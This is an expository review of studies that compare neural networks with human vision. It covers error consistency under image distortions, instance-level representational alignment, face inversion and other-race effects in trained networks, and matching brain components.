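In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by grouping distortions according to how much they reduced people's accuracy. Vision-language models such as CLIP matched people's errors most consistently. On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than transformers trained only on images did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On very difficult images, the transformers' errors were more like people's. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. The models tested date from 2022 or earlier.

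Xu and colleagues also found that moderate distortions often create "false leads", which lead several people, and sometimes the models too, to the same wrong answer. This suggests that people and models share some features even when both are wrong.

These summary figures all combine categories, so a rise in kappa could mean that newer models fail on the same images as people, or only that they do poorly on the same categories. Matching difficulty separately for each category, as Xu and colleagues did for each distortion, would help distinguish these two explanations.

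### Comparing representations one image at a time

An image that everyone recognises produces no errors to compare. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) instead compare networks' internal features and give every image its own score.

Two networks may contain the same information in a different arrangement. One might use its first feature for stripes and its second for fur, while the other does the reverse. The method removes such differences as follows:

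1. It records every network's features for the same large set of photographs, adding zeros where a network has fewer features than the others.
2. It averages the networks' features to make a template.
3. It rotates or reflects each network's features to fit the template as closely as possible. This leaves the distances between photographs within a network unchanged.
4. It averages the rotated features to make a new template, called a barycentre, and repeats the fitting until the template hardly changes.
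5. It applies the same rotations to new photographs and compares the results.

The score for photograph *j* is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the *N* networks:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p \neq q} \cos(y_{pj},\, y_{qj})$$

Here $y_{pj}$ is network *p*'s rotated list of features for that photograph.

Suppose two networks align best when the second network's two features are swapped. One fence photograph has the features (0.9, 0.1) in the first network and (0.1, 0.9) in the second. The swap makes them identical, so the score is 1. Another fence photograph has the features (0.8, 0.2) in both networks. The swap changes the second network's values to (0.2, 0.8), so the score is only 0.47. The two networks' representations therefore match much more closely for the first photograph than for the second.

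Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet photographs and scored another 5,000. Photographs with high scores were mostly clear, typical examples of their category, while those with low scores were often cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. The scores were similar whether the researchers compared convolutional networks or transformers, and whether the networks were trained with or without labels. Networks with random weights gave unrelated scores, so the pattern depends on learning.

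This is evidence that agreement between networks varies within categories. However, "typical" here means close to the centre of the category in feature space, so the finding doesn't show that people would find the same photographs typical.

Agreement among networks was also a poor guide to human perception. For photographs from the THINGS collection, the agreement scores had no significant relationship with how easily people recognised the object, how consistently they named it or how well they remembered the picture. Saha and colleagues then applied the method to brain scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 images. The images that produced the most similar responses across people were largely different from those that produced the most similar features across networks. Networks that represent a photograph similarly may therefore still represent it differently from people.

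When the researchers left a category out of the photographs used for fitting, its scores were largely unrelated to those they had obtained with the category included. This limits the method's use for comparing categories, since a low score for fences would mean little if the fitting set had contained no fences.

### What category averages can settle

A large mismatch in category averages is good evidence against a shared representation. If people could easily tell bears from dogs but a network often confused them, the network would have to be using different features or weighting them differently. A match is much weaker evidence for a shared representation, because the ImageNet networks matched people's errors when averaged over whole categories but not on single images.

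The image-level failure doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because the 0.62 for Inception-v3 covers all 24 objects, and the network could still match people closely on a few of them.

Calculating a separate correlation for each object could reveal such a group, but ten images per object are too few. Even without noise in the scores, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 would run from about −0.02 to 0.90. With all 100 images per object, it would narrow to between 0.48 and 0.73. Rajalingham and colleagues collected an average of about 270 human answers for each of the remaining images, so a category with a consistency of 0.95 should stand out.

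The 100 images of each object show the same 3D model from different angles, so a result for the zebra images would be about one zebra. A test of the category would need images of different zebras.

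## Faces in networks trained on faces and on objects

Faces are a good category for testing whether training can make a network more human-like on one category alone. Psychologists have measured face recognition in more detail than recognition of almost anything else, so there is a fairly definite list of things a human-like network should do. Researchers can also choose what a network is trained on.

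The best-known item on the list is the inversion effect, in which turning a photograph upside down makes most objects a little harder to recognise and faces much harder. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why faces are and are not special*, reported that inversion lowered recognition accuracy in earlier experiments by over 25 percentage points for faces and 2 to 10 for other objects. They also found that dog experts who could tell apart dogs of the same breed had as much trouble with upside-down photographs of that breed as with upside-down faces.

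People recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, which is known as the other-race effect. Experience seems to matter a great deal to this effect. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) cites studies of people of Asian descent whom European families had adopted at a young age. The adoptees recognised white faces at least as well as Asian ones.

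### The same design with different training

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks of the same design to identify faces, to recognise objects, or to do both. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other. The network trained on both developed largely separate systems for faces and objects. Other categories also separated, to varying degrees.

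In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) then tested such networks for signatures of human face perception. Networks trained to identify faces showed the inversion effect and the other-race effect, and they represented faces as similar or dissimilar much as people do. Networks trained on objects showed none of these signatures.

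To test whether the object networks had too few faces in their training data, Dobs and colleagues trained another network to classify objects and detect faces, using as many faces as the face network was trained on. It had to label each face only as a face, not identify the person, and the signatures still didn't appear. ImageNet classifiers are trained on fences in much the same way, with many examples but no need to tell one fence from another.

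The effects aren't specific to faces either. A network trained to distinguish cars did worse when the cars were upside down, and networks trained on upside-down faces did better with upside-down faces than with upright ones.

### Species and individuals

Cars and faces differ in many ways, so it's useful to vary how fine the distinctions are within one category. Yovel, Grosbard and Abudarham (2023), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, did this with birds. For each task, they started with a VGG-16 network trained on 500 kinds of inanimate object and retrained all its layers. The tasks were recognizing objects, bird species, individual birds and individual people's faces.

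To test a network, they measured how similar its features were for pairs of new photographs. The score, known as the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random pair from the same class is more similar than a random pair from different classes, so chance is 50%.

The table gives the size of the inversion effect as Cohen's *d*, for each network tested on the kind of image it had learned.

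| Training | 260 classes | 30 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 2.53 | 1.84 |
| Bird species | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| Individual birds | Not tested | 4.79 |
| Individual faces | 5.94 | 7.34 |

These values look very large because the standard deviation comes from 30 batches of image pairs shown to one network, and batch averages vary little. They aren't comparable with values from experiments on people, and they don't show how much a second network with the same training would differ. Their order is still informative. Learning bird species gave an effect about as large as the one for objects, and learning individual birds gave a much larger one.

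Each inversion effect appeared only in the network trained on that kind of image. This is close to what the hypothesis requires, since training on fine distinctions within a category produced a human-like weakness for that category and no other. But although every network was first trained on objects, those retrained on faces or birds no longer did better with upright objects than with inverted ones. To get selective agreement with humans in a single network, an experimenter would probably have to train it on all the categories together, as Dobs and colleagues did with faces and objects in 2022.

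None of this readily explains the chain-link fence. ImageNet has one label for all such fences, and most people have no practice at telling individual fences apart. Even ImageNet's many dog breed labels are more like labels for bird species than for individual birds. The fence image also can't be tested for an inversion effect, because a diamond mesh looks the same upside down.

### How much practice it takes

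Guy and colleagues trained 1,224 copies of VGG-16 from scratch on different numbers of white adults' faces, then tested them on new pairs of photographs. The table shows differences in AUC, in percentage points.

| Training photographs | Inversion effect, white faces | Inversion effect, Asian faces | Advantage for white over Asian faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 10–99 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
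| 100–999 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 16.4 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 17.5 |

The effects grew mainly because the networks got better at upright white faces, while improving much less on upside-down faces. Children develop in a similar way, according to studies that Guy and colleagues cite.

I trust the inversion figures more than the race figures. The inversion test used 3,506 pairs of white faces and showed the same photographs upright and inverted. The race test compared 80 pairs of white faces with 80 different pairs of Asian faces, and the 7-point advantage for white faces after fewer than 100 training photographs may be partly because the Asian pairs were harder.

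Still, the gradual increase makes it difficult to sort categories into shared and unshared ones. There's no obvious number of photographs at which a network begins to represent faces as people do. A network can also agree with people on only part of a category, since these networks specialised in upright faces of one race. The agreement also depends on which people the experimenter compares the networks with, because someone who grew up among Asian faces would have the opposite other-race effect. Guy and colleagues cite work by Akbari and Dobs (2025) in which training on both Asian and white faces greatly reduced the effect.

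### What object training can do

Some networks trained on objects do have a face inversion effect, at least on an easier task. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer of each to classify pictures as faces or objects. Turning faces upside down lowered the networks' scores by 5 to 8 points, while turning objects upside down didn't lower any network's score.

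They interpret this as evidence that face processing can develop from general object recognition. But the 5-to-8-point effect comes from a task that involves telling faces from objects, whereas the signatures in the 2023 study by Dobs and colleagues are mostly about recognising whose face it is. Zhao and colleagues retrained the last layer to identify 1,000 people in a separate experiment.

They also assumed that the networks had not been trained on human faces, because ImageNet had blurred them. But PyTorch's standard weights for most of these networks predate the blurring, which was done in 2021, so their training images probably included many faces in the background. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) describes an AlexNet trained without faces that had no inversion effect. However, Zhao and colleagues report that their effects persisted in networks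 pretrained on a different image collection with the animals removed.

Evidence from similarity judgments is more favorable to object training. In *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six VGG-16 networks with 864 people, who arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. One network was trained to identify people in real photographs, and another to recognize ImageNet's object categories. The other four were trained on computer-generated faces or to reconstruct their input.

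The faces were artificial 3D heads seen from the front, the same kind of heads seen from various angles, or photorealistic faces. For each kind, the researchers used random pairs and pairs chosen to make the networks disagree.

On random photorealistic faces, the face-trained network matched people better than the other five networks, which fits the 2023 result. On random heads at various angles, the object-trained network did slightly better than the face-trained one, by about enough to raise a correlation from 0.40 to 0.46. Across all conditions, these two networks were statistically indistinguishable from each other and from a third, which had learned to infer the shape, texture, pose and lighting of artificial faces. All three scored well below the maximum that variation between people allowed.

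So a network trained on objects can have much of the information people use to compare faces, even if "face" was not one of its training labels. This is easier to explain if categories share features than if the network learns each category separately.

A network may even need training on objects to reproduce some human responses to faces. People often see faces in things like electrical sockets, which psychologists call pareidolia. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) compared networks with people's behaviour and magnetic recordings of their brain activity. Networks whose training included object categories represented these illusory faces more like people do than networks trained without them did. Training a network to identify faces can therefore make it more human-like on one test of faces and leave it less human-like on another.

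### Matching weaknesses and matching features

A network trained only on upright faces will do worse on upside-down ones, whatever features it uses, so an inversion effect alone doesn't show that it represents faces as people do. Two observers could both have trouble with inverted faces even if one identifies people by the distance between their eyes and the other by their eyebrows. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, make the general point that a network has to use features equivalent to those people use, as well as match their performance.

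Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial face recognition systems on pairs of photographs, one of which had been altered to change the person's apparent sex or race. The systems accepted matches that people would reject, and the most accurate systems accepted the most such matches. Sex and race evidently affect these systems' decisions less than they affect people's. Yet the same pairs tended to be difficult for both people and the systems, so the similarities they rely on overlap to some extent.

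Experimenters can respond to this objection by testing the features too. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, either changed the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth or replaced the eyes or mouth with another person's. Both face-trained networks they tested responded to both kinds of change, but more to the spacing. Psychologists have long treated sensitivity to spacing as a mark of human expertise with faces. Daube and colleagues asked people to rate how much artificial 3D faces resembled four people they knew. Networks predicted the ratings better when they used more of the same shape and texture features as the raters.

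Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that models of vision should explain experiments that manipulate variables instead of competing to make the best predictions. The face experiments described here partly meet that demand from Bowers, one of the psychologists who proposed the hypothesis about shared categories, because they turn faces over, move their eyes and change what a network learns. I think the evidence supports a partial overlap between the features that face-trained networks and people use for faces, but not the claim that they weight those features in the same way.

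### Faces and other categories in the brain

Brain scans offer another way to compare categories, since some areas of visual cortex respond mainly to one kind of thing. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways*, used scans of four people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs. They put the responses in a table *D*, with a row for each photograph and a column for each small volume of brain tissue, and split it into two simpler tables:

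$$D \approx RW$$

*R* gives the response of each of 20 components to each photograph, and *W* gives the contribution of each component to each volume of tissue. Neither table may contain negative numbers. The method uses no information about what the photographs show.

In the ventral stream, the pathway most involved in recognising objects, it nevertheless found components for faces, scenes, bodies, food and text. The face component was the clearest. Its responses correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings of how prominent faces were in the photographs, compared with 0.60 for food and 0.44 for text.

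Marvi and colleagues applied the same method to networks trained on ImageNet, then compared them with the brain by checking which photographs tended to activate the same component most strongly. The correlation was 0.187 for the ventral stream and about 0.05 for the two other pathways they tested. These figures cover whole pathways, so they don't measure whether the networks match the brain better on faces than on food. The networks' components included some for faces, scenes, words and animals. Food and bodies aren't among the examples, but the examples were found by looking through the components, not by a systematic test.

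They also paired each brain component with a network component and averaged the 20 correlations between their responses. The separate correlations would be more useful here because they would show whether faces stand out.

A high correlation for faces might still mean only that both components distinguish faces from everything else, but the brain's responses contain finer information. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) describes networks fitted to the responses of separate brain areas. The network fitted to the fusiform face area, which responds most strongly to faces, was better at telling people apart than networks fitted to other areas or a network trained on a visual task. A stricter comparison would therefore use only photographs of faces and check whether the brain and the network respond similarly to the same people.
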